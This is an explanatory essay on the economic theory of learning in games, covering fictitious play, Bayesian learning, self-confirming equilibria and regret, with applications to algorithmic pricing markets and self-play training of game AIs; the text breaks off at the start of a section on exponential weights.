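# What the economic theory of learning in games predicts for populations of AI learners

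## What does it mean for players to learn a game?

The theory of learning in games studies where play ends up when players adjust to experience. Most of game theory works with equilibria, states in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and assumes the players have already reached one. In learning theory, players start with some strategy, often a random one, see how they did, change what they do and play again. The theorist works out whether this process settles, and where. Each player tries to earn as much as it can while finding out how the others behave. Equilibrium, if it comes, is a by-product and not something the players are trying to reach, as Fudenberg and Levine (2009) stress in *Learning and Equilibrium*.

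Economists developed the theory for people and firms, and there it has an awkward gap: nobody can see the rule by which a person learns. Fudenberg and Levine point out that laboratory data do little to tell one candidate rule from another. Software is different. The developers of a pricing algorithm write its learning rule down, so a theorem about that rule may apply to it exactly. (With large language models, which adapt to a conversation by means that nobody programmed, the gap opens again.)

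### Best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player from every combination of actions. The stage game is the one-round game that players repeat. Here is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from *Whither Game Theory?* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2016). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
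| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is the best response either way, and the same is true for the column player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

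Some games have no equilibrium in fixed actions. In matching pennies two players each show one side of a coin; one of them wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. The way out is a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability. When both players show heads half the time, neither can do better with anything else. Once players can mix, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium. The general definition, which Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *The Confluence of Networks, Games, and Learning*, set out in full, needs only a little notation. Write $\sigma_i$ for player $i$'s mixed strategy, $\sigma_{-i}$ for everybody else's and $u_i$ for $i$'s expected payoff. Then $\sigma^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative $\sigma_i$,

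$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*).$$

What learning leads to depends largely on the kind of game. In a zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a coordination game, players want to match each other's actions, as drivers do when they choose a side of the road, and there are several equilibria. In a potential game, one function reflects every player's incentives. When a single player switches action, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If players take turns improving their own payoffs, the function therefore rises until no player can raise it by switching alone, and the players are then at a Nash equilibrium.

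Most economists now think of equilibrium as something players learn. Fudenberg and Levine explain why with the example of rush-hour traffic, the textbook potential game, in which drivers choose among roads that slow down as they fill. No commuter could work out the rational choices of a million others, so commuters try routes until no other route is faster. Reasoning from first principles also couldn't have told the first drivers whether to keep left or right. Laboratory evidence supports this view too. Subjects' first choices seldom resemble an equilibrium, but in many games they move towards one as the subjects play again and see the results.

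### What repetition allows

Players who will meet again can reward and punish each other, so the equilibrium of the stage game becomes a poor predictor of their play. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma follow a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Each values a payoff one round away at $\delta$ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. Cooperating gives a discounted average payoff of 2. Defecting earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted average of $3(1-\delta) + \delta$. Cooperation is therefore a best response whenever $\delta$ is at least 1/2.

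When players are patient, many other outcomes are also equilibria. Defecting in every round is still one. In another, both players cooperate in 70% of rounds, and in the other 30% the row player defects while the column player cooperates. The row player then averages 2.3 per round and the column player 1.4. The column player keeps cooperating in those rounds because refusing would lead to permanent defection and an average of 1.

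The general result is the folk theorem, which game theorists knew and passed around before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state it in terms of a player's reservation value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible:

$$v_i^* = \min_{\sigma_{-i}} \max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

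In the prisoner's dilemma, the reservation value is 1. If the players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that the stage game can produce and that gives each player more than its reservation value. The proof generalizes the grim trigger. Everyone follows the agreed pattern, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its reservation value from then on. This loss outweighs any momentary gain from departing.

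Such a threat may not be believable, because punishing can hurt the punisher too. But Fudenberg and Maskin prove that, with two players, punishments of limited length that both sides would want to carry out support the same range of outcomes. With three or more players, the result needs one further condition on the payoffs. Cooperation also depends on the game having no known last round. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start.

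The folk theorem thus identifies the outcomes that patient players can sustain, but not which one they will reach. With the payoffs above, cooperation is an equilibrium from $\delta = 1/2$ upward. But suppose a player must choose between tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, and always defecting. If she thinks her partner is equally likely to follow either strategy, she prefers tit-for-tat only from $\delta = 2/3$. Fudenberg and Levine report that this stricter criterion matches laboratory results fairly well. The thresholds differ because of the loss from cooperating while the partner defects, which doesn't affect whether full cooperation is an equilibrium but does matter to people who are unsure of their partners. Learning theorists try to work out which of the many equilibria players will reach, if any, given how they adjust.

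### What a learner observes, and whom it meets

A learning rule is a procedure that turns what a player has observed so far into its next choice. Li and colleagues write it in a form that covers most of the rules economists study:

$$\sigma_i^{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_i^t + \lambda\, F_i(I_i^t).$$

Here $I_i^t$ is everything player $i$ has observed up to round $t$, $F_i$ turns those observations into a strategy, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the new strategy replaces the old. In fictitious play, one of the oldest examples, $F_i$ is a best response to the frequencies of the opponents' past actions.

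The contents of $I_i^t$ matter as much as the rule applied to them. Under full-information feedback, the learner finds out after each round what every one of its actions would have earned. Under bandit feedback (named after slot machines), it finds out only what its chosen action earned. A shop that charged 1.60 knows its sales at that price but can only guess its sales at 1.50, unless it can see its rivals' prices and knows how buyers respond to them. A bandit learner therefore has to explore by sometimes taking actions that look inferior to find out what they earn. When the game repeats, even full information about a round shows only what a price cut would have earned today, given the prices rivals actually charged. The shop would have to cut its price to find out how rivals would respond tomorrow.

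"Settling down" can also mean two things. Time-average play, the share of rounds so far in which the players chose each combination of actions, can settle, or the players' current strategies can settle. The second is called last-iterate convergence and is the stronger property. Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 review gives an example that shows how much the two can differ. Two players earn 1 each if they choose different actions and nothing if they choose the same one. If they start with the same action, under fictitious play they both switch every round, forever, so they always match and earn 0. Yet each player's own record tends to half and half, as in the mixed equilibrium, which would pay them each 1/2 a round on average. In a market, the difference matters in practice because customers pay today's price, not the average since the algorithm was installed.

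In two-player zero-sum games, theorists can say how much limited feedback slows algorithms designed to converge to equilibrium. They measure distance from equilibrium by how much the players could still gain by best-responding. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), under bandit feedback that distance can shrink no faster than $t^{-1/2}$ for the average strategies, and the best rate that holds with high probability for the current strategies is $t^{-1/4}$. At these rates, cutting the distance to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds for the averages and 10,000 times as many for the current strategies. If each player also sees the opponent's actions, the current strategies can converge at $t^{-1/2}$ too, using an algorithm the paper provides. With full and noiseless information, current strategies can even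 converge faster than their average, as they do under a standard algorithm cited in *The Harder Path* (2026).

A learner may face the same few rivals every round, or a new partner drawn at random each time from a large population. In a large population, it makes sense to take the others' behaviour as given. Fudenberg and Levine note that a player is unlikely to meet its current partner again soon, or even anyone who has met someone who met that partner, so it is not worth giving up payoff now to influence later play. A mixed strategy can also describe the population as a whole, so "two-thirds left" can mean that two-thirds of its members always go left. In the biological models that Sandholm (2007) surveys in *Evolution and Learning in Games*, individuals do not learn. Their actions are fixed from birth, and selection and mutation change the make-up of the population.

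When two sellers face only each other, each one's price today affects what the other learns, and each can threaten to punish the other later, as in the folk theorem. They may also pick up habits that work only with this one partner. Researchers check for this by re-matching, or pairing agents that trained separately and seeing whether their behaviour persists.

### Q-learning and policy gradients

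The best-known simulations of algorithmic pricing, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ (the situation it finds itself in) and every action $a$. The entry is a running estimate of the total discounted payoff from taking $a$ in $s$ and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. When the learner takes $a$ in state $s$, earns $\pi$ and lands in state $s'$, it revises that one entry:

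$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on new evidence, and the discount factor $\delta$ is the weight on future profits. Suppose the entry for some price is 5.00, the price has just earned a profit of 0.30, and the best entry in the next state is 5.40. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the new evidence is $0.30 + 0.95 \times 5.40 = 5.43$, and the entry moves to about 5.06. Q-learning is slow because each update changes only one entry.

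The learner also needs to explore. With probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ decline over time as $e^{-\beta t}$. At $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, the value they analyse most closely, $\varepsilon$ takes about 173,000 rounds to fall to one half.

For a single learner in an environment with stable rules, Q-learning converges to the best policy, provided the learner explores enough. This guarantee doesn't hold when several Q-learners play the same game, because each is part of the others' environment and keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues could only check after running their simulations whether the learners had settled, and whether they had settled on an equilibrium.

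Policy-gradient learning directly adjusts the parameters that set the probability of each action, rather than choosing from a table of values. It makes actions that earned more than some benchmark, such as the average of several attempts, more likely and the rest less likely.

### Where an AI agent can learn

An agent usually does most of its learning in training. Calvano and colleagues presume that firms train pricing algorithms offline before using them with customers, much as AlphaGo played Go against itself for weeks before it met human professionals. They point out that the comparison is imperfect, because good moves in Go are good against any opponent, while pricing involves coordination. An algorithm's training partners may have coordinated in a way that its market rivals never learned.

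An AI model can keep learning after deployment through further updates to its weights, the numbers that training sets. A language-model agent (a large language model that receives a goal and a history in text and chooses actions) can also learn with its weights fixed, from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared these two ways of learning. They gave a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks, such as a series of bugs in one code repository, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. When nothing carried over between tasks, the model succeeded in 28.8% of attempts. With records of its earlier attempts in the context, it succeeded in 49.4%, and adding policy-gradient updates to the weights raised this to 51.6%.

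An external memory extends the context further by letting the agent write notes to a store and read the relevant ones back later. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a memory that the agent filled with verdicts and corrections from its own work raised the success rate of the model Mistral Large to 2.6 times its rate with a fixed store of documents. Such methods matter because, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), the cost and complexity of retraining lead most developers to deploy language-model agents with fixed weights. None of these experiments included an opponent, though, and learning where things are in an unchanging database is much easier than learning about a rival who is also learning.

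Developers and users do some of the learning when they drop agents that perform badly and copy ones that perform well. Calvano and colleagues rely on this when they argue that firms would soon abandon an algorithm that grossly failed to optimise. The mix of agents in the population then changes even if no single agent learns anything, as in the biological models.

A frozen agent, with fixed weights and no memory from one encounter to the next, does not learn, but it can still react. For example, a frozen Q-learner whose state includes the rival's last price may answer a price cut with a cut of its own because that response is already in its table. It cannot change the table. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) argues that frozen agents are the case that matters for deployment, since developers train the policy offline before it reaches a market.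 Theorems about learning then apply to the agent's training. In the market, the agent plays a fixed strategy, which a rival that does learn may find a way to exploit.

### A market with two sellers

The market that Calvano and colleagues simulated has become the standard test bed for pricing algorithms. Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment, round after round (economists call this Bertrand competition). With the number of potential buyers set to 1, the sales of firm $i$ are

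$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i - p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a_1 - p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a_2 - p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}.$$

In this logit formula, a product sells more the further its quality $a_i$ exceeds its price $p_i$, and $a_0$ is the appeal of buying neither product. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the products are; as it falls towards zero, they become perfect substitutes. Profit is $\pi_i = (p_i - c)\,q_i$, where $c$ is the cost of a unit. In the baseline, quality is 2, cost is 1, $a_0$ is 0, $\mu$ is 1/4 and the discount factor is 0.95.

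Both benchmark prices come from setting the derivative of profit to zero. When firm $i$ raises its price slightly, it loses sales at the rate $q_i(1-q_i)/\mu$, so its profit is highest where its margin $p_i - c$ equals $\mu/(1-q_i)$. Both firms meet this condition at a price of about 1.473, where each serves 47% of the buyers. This is the Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and any higher price is supracompetitive. A monopolist that owned both products would lose sales only when buyers left the market, not when they switched products, so its margin would be $\mu/(1-q_1-q_2)$ and its price about 1.925.

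| Prices | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.662, firm 2 charges 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

This pricing game is another prisoner's dilemma. The price of 1.662 is firm 1's best response to a rival charging the monopoly price, and it leaves that rival worse off than competition would. Grim-trigger strategies can sustain the monopoly price once $\delta$ reaches about 0.4, and these firms have a $\delta$ of 0.95. Equilibrium theory therefore allows the competitive price of 1.473, the monopoly price of 1.925 and a wide range in between. Q-learners in this market tend to end up well above 1.473 because of how they learn.

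Each algorithm chooses from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. There are therefore 225 states, and each firm's table has 3,375 entries.

Researchers report where such a market ends up with a collusion index, which is 0 at the Nash benchmark and 1 at the monopoly benchmark. Calvano and colleagues measure it on profit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso on price:

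$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}, \qquad CI = \frac{\bar p - p^N}{p^M - p^N}.$$

The bars mark averages after learning, and $N$ and $M$ mark the Nash and monopoly benchmarks. The two indices differ because profit flattens out as the price nears the monopoly level. If both firms charge 1.70, about halfway between the benchmarks, the price index is 0.50 and the profit index is 0.71. A price index of 0.67 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.87. Small values also need careful interpretation because the grid of 15 prices skips the exact Nash price, and two firms that settle on the first grid price above it already have a profit index of about 0.12.

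## What happens when players forecast each other and best-respond?

The oldest model of a player who forecasts its opponent is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player treats the frequencies of its opponents' past actions as a forecast and best-responds to it. (Brown pictured a player running the rounds in its head, hence the name. Theorists now usually mean rounds that really happen.) If $\bar\sigma_{-i}^t$ stands for the frequencies of the opponents' actions after $t$ rounds, player $i$ chooses

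$$a_i^{t+1} \in \arg\max_a u_i(a, \bar\sigma_{-i}^t).$$

### Eight rounds of matching pennies

Suppose the row player wins 1 from the column player when the coins match and loses 1 when they differ. Both players start with heads. If a player's two actions look equally good, it switches from the one it used last.

| Round | Row shows | Column shows | Row's heads so far | Column's heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
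| 1 | Heads | Heads | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | Tails | Heads | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 6 | Tails | Heads | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 7 | Heads | Heads | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 8 | Heads | Heads | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

In round 2 each player has seen only heads, so the row player shows heads to match and the column player shows tails to differ. The column player has now shown heads and tails once each, so the row player is indifferent and switches to tails. After that, each player alternates between longer runs of heads and tails, which soon last four rounds each. Neither player's counts of heads and tails ever differ by more than two, so after 1,000 rounds both have shown heads between 49.9% and 50.1% of the time. The frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium even though the players never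 stop switching.

The tie rule affects how quickly the frequencies converge. If a tied player repeats its last action, the row player's runs last 3, 10 and then 18 rounds, and they keep growing. The frequencies still approach one half, because each run is a smaller share of the whole history than the one before, but they do so more slowly.

### Where fictitious play converges

If the players' action frequencies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. Each player ends up best-responding to frequencies very close to the limit, so any action it keeps using must be a best response to that limit. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) lists the main classes of games where the frequencies do converge: two-player zero-sum games, potential games, and games with two actions per player, although in some degenerate two-by-two games certain tie-breaking rules can prevent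 it. There is no general guarantee outside these classes, and Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which even the frequencies cycle forever.

In zero-sum games, fictitious play can also approach the set of equilibria without settling on any one of them. In one of Moon's examples, the row player guesses left or right, and the column player picks left, right or a fixed fee. The row player receives 1 for a correct guess, nothing for a wrong one, and 1/4 whenever the column player pays the fee. In equilibrium the column player always pays, and the row player may guess left anywhere from 25% to 75% of the time. Under fictitious play the row player's frequencies get closer to that range but never settle on a point in it. While the column player is paying the fee, both guesses earn the same, so the row player's tally of the column player's past choices still favours one side.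 The row player keeps guessing that side until its frequencies leave the range and the column player stops paying.

### How fast it converges

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates how fast fictitious play converges. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) works out the sequence when both players start with rock and settle ties in a fixed order: one round of rock, three of paper, five of scissors, seven of rock and so on. The gap, which is the total the two players could still gain by best-responding, shrinks as $t^{-1/2}$, from about 0.044 after 900 rounds to about 0.0044 after 90,000.

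In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play does at least this well in every zero-sum game. Julia Robinson's 1951 convergence proof gives a much weaker guarantee: the error shrinks at a rate of $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ for players with $m$ and $n$ actions. If each player has ten actions, reducing the error tenfold could take $10^{18}$ times as many rounds under this guarantee.

The conjecture stood for decades until Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, disproved it using an adversary who breaks every tie so as to slow the players down. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, then recovered Karlin's rate for a class that includes the same games by breaking ties in a fixed order, which suggested that the slowdown might depend on how ties were broken. Wang later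 built a game with ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$, even though no ties occur after the first round. The game couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that each copy undoes the progress of the others.

*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) gives the most general result so far. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, it constructs a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the first round, so no single exponent covers all zero-sum games. A computer proof checker has confirmed the construction. Shrinking the gap tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds with 20 actions, and a hundred million times as many with 76. These games are contrived, and simulations had long suggested Karlin's rate, so typical games may well converge faster.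 Nobody has yet characterized the games that do.

The slowness comes from moving in discrete steps. Sorin (2015), in *Topics on strategic learning*, analyzes the version in which players adjust continuously. Measured in logarithmic time, $s = \ln t$, the gap $W$ obeys $dW/ds = -W$, so it falls as $1/t$ in every zero-sum game. Players who move in whole rounds overshoot. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) describes a recent variant, anticipatory fictitious play, which tries to correct for this by having each player respond to the record of past play plus the action its opponent is about to take.

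Fictitious play can be much slower in potential games. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which two players always receive the same payoff, and the payoffs rise along a spiral path through the table to a single best cell. With $n$ actions each, the number of rounds fictitious play needs can grow at least in proportion to $4^n\left((n/2-2)!\right)^4$, however ties are broken. For 20 actions this expression is about $3 \times 10^{30}$, whereas players who took turns best-responding to each other's latest action would reach the best cell in 38 moves. Fictitious play is slow here because it weights all past rounds equally, so each new action has to outweigh an ever longer record.

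### Smooth fictitious play

Anyone who knows that a player follows fictitious play can work out its next action and, in matching pennies, beat it every round. Smooth fictitious play, which Fudenberg and David Kreps introduced, makes the player less predictable by having it randomize. In the usual version, the probability of action $k$ is

$$\sigma_k = \frac{e^{U_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{U_j/\tau}},$$

where $U_k$ is what $k$ would have earned on average against the opponent's past actions and $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. Suppose the column player has shown heads 60% of the time. Heads would then have earned the row player 0.2 a round and tails −0.2. With $\tau = 0.2$ the row player shows heads with probability 0.88, and with $\tau = 1$ it does so with probability 0.60.

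A small change in the record now causes only a small change in behaviour, so the current strategies settle when the frequencies do. This doesn't happen with ordinary fictitious play in matching pennies. The limit is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. For small $\tau$, this is close to a Nash equilibrium. According to *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (2026), Josef Hofbauer and Sandholm proved convergence to a quantal response equilibrium in the same classes of games where ordinary fictitious play converges.

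Both versions assume the opponent draws each action from the same fixed mixture, which is false while the opponent is also learning. In the matching-pennies example, the column player's runs of four are obvious, but the row player only counts heads and tails and ignores their order.

### Bayesian players and the grain of truth

A more sophisticated player would consider the whole strategies its opponents might use in the repeated game, including strategies that react and learn. It would start with a probability for each, update these by Bayes' rule after every round, and choose its own strategy to maximize its discounted payoff. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that such players eventually predict each other accurately and play something close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem relies on a demanding premise, called the "grain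 of truth", that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies its opponents actually use.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose each player thinks its partner is equally likely to follow the grim trigger strategy or to defect always. If $\delta$ is above 2/3, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat, cooperating at first is worth the risk, so both players adopt grim trigger. They see each other cooperate in round 1, rule out constant defection, and cooperate forever. If $\delta$ is below 2/3, both defect from the start and become certain that the other always will. In both cases, each player initially gave probability 1/2 to its partner's actual strategy. Both outcomes are equilibria, as the theorem guarantees, but the players' initial beliefs and patience determine which one they reach.

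Even then, the guarantee is only approximate. In *Limits to Rational Learning*, Levy (2015) showed that play in this model can stay far from every exact equilibrium.

It is harder to explain where the grain of truth would come from. No belief lets a player forecast every opponent accurately. For any rule that forecasts an opponent with two actions, there is a possible opponent who plays left whenever the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and right otherwise. The rule's forecast is then off by at least 1/2 in every round. So a player has to limit its beliefs to a smaller set of strategies, and Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, asked whether any reasonable set would work. He required sets that favour no particular outcome in advance, such as the set of all strategies that remember at most the last ten rounds. If such a set contains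 a strategy, it also contains the trivial variants that swap one action for another.

In matching pennies this leads to a contradiction. Let $s$ be a deterministic strategy in the row player's set. The column player's set then contains a strategy $s'$ that beats $s$ in every round. If the row player's beliefs allowed it to learn to predict $s'$, it would give up $s$, since mixing evenly would at least break even. So $s$ can't be optimal for a row player able to learn to predict every strategy in the column player's set. Randomized strategies don't help, because a randomized strategy is optimal only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are optimal too. A player who can predict every ten-round strategy will want to use a more complicated one, which its opponent, reasoning in the same way, has ruled out. Nachbar concludes only that open-minded beliefs are not enough to make learning succeed,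 not that learning must fail.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, partly avoids Nachbar's negative result. Nachbar requires players to be able to learn any path of play that the set of strategies could produce, including absurd ones, but an equilibrium only requires them to learn the path that optimizing players actually follow. Suppose two drivers crash unless they choose the same side of the road. The problematic opponent in Nachbar's argument would always pick the other side, but an optimizing driver would never do this because he would crash too, so nobody needs to learn to predict it. Norman shows that in coordination games, even players who start with a uniform belief over all strategies of some bounded memory can learn to coordinate.

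The conflict remains in matching pennies, at least for impatient players, because an opponent who beats you every round is best-responding. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, excludes such games when extending Norman's approach to language-model agents that sample from their beliefs.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) offers another, more abstract way to avoid the contradiction. It describes a rich class of strategies over which Bayesian players can hold beliefs that meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Nachbar's argument requires the class to contain optimal strategies that never randomize, and this one need not. The drawback is computability, because a program can approach the strategies in this class ever more closely but may be unable to detect when it has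 finished.

### Wrong beliefs that nobody tests

All these players learn from what happens, and what happens depends on what they try. They can therefore end up in what Fudenberg and Levine call a self-confirming equilibrium, where each player best-responds to beliefs that fit everything it observes but may be wrong about the results of actions it never tries. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

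Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, give an example with commuters who choose between two routes. Route B always takes, say, half an hour. Route A causes a one-hour delay with a probability equal to the share of commuters who use it, and otherwise takes no time. Commuters observe only the route they take, and newcomers expect a delay on A with probability 3/4. A commuter who tries A once therefore expects to lose a quarter of an hour. Even if A turned out to be always clear, it would save only half an hour on each later trip, worth $\tfrac12\cdot\beta/(1-\beta)$ hours today to a commuter who discounts each successive trip by a factor of $\beta$. When $\beta$ is below 1/3, this is less than the expected loss, so everybody takes B forever and never learns that A, being empty, has no delay.

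More patient commuters have more reason to experiment. Researchers have long asked whether patience is enough, because when everyone experiments, what they are learning about also changes. In the standard model, members of large populations meet at random and observe only their own matches, and newcomers who know nothing replace those who leave. Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1993 that play in such a population approaches a Nash equilibrium as its members become patient and long-lived, provided that lifetimes grow sufficiently faster than patience. Fudenberg and He reached a similar result in 2018 with random lifetimes. In their November 2026 paper, patience and lifetimes can grow at any relative rates.

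The proof relies on the fact that a very patient player could try every action many times and then stick with the best, losing little on average. An optimal player must therefore expect to do at least as well. The difficult part is showing that it also does well in its actual environment, which it may have thought unlikely. To show this, Fudenberg and He assume that players' beliefs don't give any possibility too little weight and don't link behaviour in different situations too strongly. They construct a three-player game in which beliefs that link situations too strongly keep play away from Nash equilibrium however patient the players are, because what a player sees in one situation discourages it from experimenting in another.

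In the commuting example, patience brings the share on route A to one half, where both routes are equally fast on average. The average journey still takes half an hour, as it did when nobody used A, because congestion cancels the benefit of commuters correcting their mistake. A toll on A equivalent to a quarter of an hour would reduce the share on A to a quarter and the average journey to about 26 minutes, not counting the toll.

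Two pricing algorithms that face only each other are in a very different setting from this one, and software often explores on a fixed schedule rather than for as long as exploring is worthwhile. As a result, beliefs about untested price cuts can persist.

### Fictitious play in AI training

Poker and StarCraft have too many situations to tabulate a best response. But fictitious play needs only a procedure that finds a good response to a given opponent, and Wang notes that this made it possible to extend the method to games with many moves and then to neural networks. In neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver published in 2016, each agent has two networks. One uses Q-learning to find the best response it can to the opponents it meets. The other learns to imitate the first network's choices over all of training, so it approximates the agent's time-average play.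 The agent acts mostly through the second network during training, so its opponents learn to respond to its average play. The second network is also the one to keep after training, because the convergence theorems are about average play.

Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keep the old policies themselves. (A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions.) Starting from one or a few policies, the developers repeat four steps:

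1. Play every policy in the collection against every other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and compute a mixture over the policies, for instance its Nash equilibrium.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Freeze the new policy and add it to the collection.

In rock-paper-scissors, a collection of policies that starts with rock adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium of the resulting three-by-three table is the even mixture, which no new policy can beat, so the process stops. If each new policy trained only against the latest one, the sequence would cycle endlessly through rock, paper and scissors. If each trained against all the policies so far, weighted equally and counting repeats, the process would be fictitious play, with its runs of one, three and five.

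DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human StarCraft II players in 2019, used a looser version called league training. Its main agents played partly against their current selves and partly against frozen past versions of the agents in the league, and they played more often against opponents that tended to beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or the whole league, and frozen copies of them also joined the league. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 the same year, had no exploiters and played about 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

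A collection of past opponents contains only the strategies those opponents tried. KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play, was far stronger than any human when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games, mostly by leading KataGo into circular formations that it misjudged. Like the commuters who never tried route A, KataGo was wrong about positions that its own play rarely produced.

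Researchers still use fictitious play to compute equilibria, for example in the auctions that *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* examines. It seems to play little part in training today's general-purpose language models. From what their developers have described, most of the reinforcement learning consists of tasks with graded answers and no opponent. Kang considers it impractical to put independently developed agents through the same strategic training. Agents from two companies may therefore meet in the market without having trained against each other. If they are setting prices there, the game isn't zero-sum, so even a league that had converged perfectly in training would lack the guarantee that fictitious play has in poker.

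## What does a no-regret guarantee imply about play?

Fictitious play treats opponents as drawing their actions from a fixed mixture, and a player who uses it can do badly when they don't. No-regret learning rules assume nothing about the opponents. They guarantee that, over many rounds, no simple alternative to what the player did would have earned noticeably more. This guarantee applies to each player separately, but when every player has it, it also restricts their joint play.

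### Two kinds of regret

Write $u_a^t$ for what action $a$ would have earned a player in round $t$, given what the others did, and $a^t$ for the action the player chose. Its external regret per round after $n$ rounds is

$$R^{\text{ext}}_n = \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n \left(u_a^t - u_{a^t}^t\right).$$

For swap regret, the comparison is with every rule $f$ that replaces each action with some action, possibly the same one:

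$$R^{\text{swap}}_n = \max_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n \left(u_{f(a^t)}^t - u_{a^t}^t\right).$$

Suppose a shop charges 1.50 on weekdays and 1.80 at weekends. Its external regret compares its profit with the profit from charging one price all week. Its swap regret also covers changes such as charging 1.60 on weekdays and keeping the weekend price the same. Swap regret is therefore never smaller than external regret. A learner is no-regret, in either sense, if its regret per round goes to zero (or below) against every possible sequence of payoffs.

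### Exponential weights

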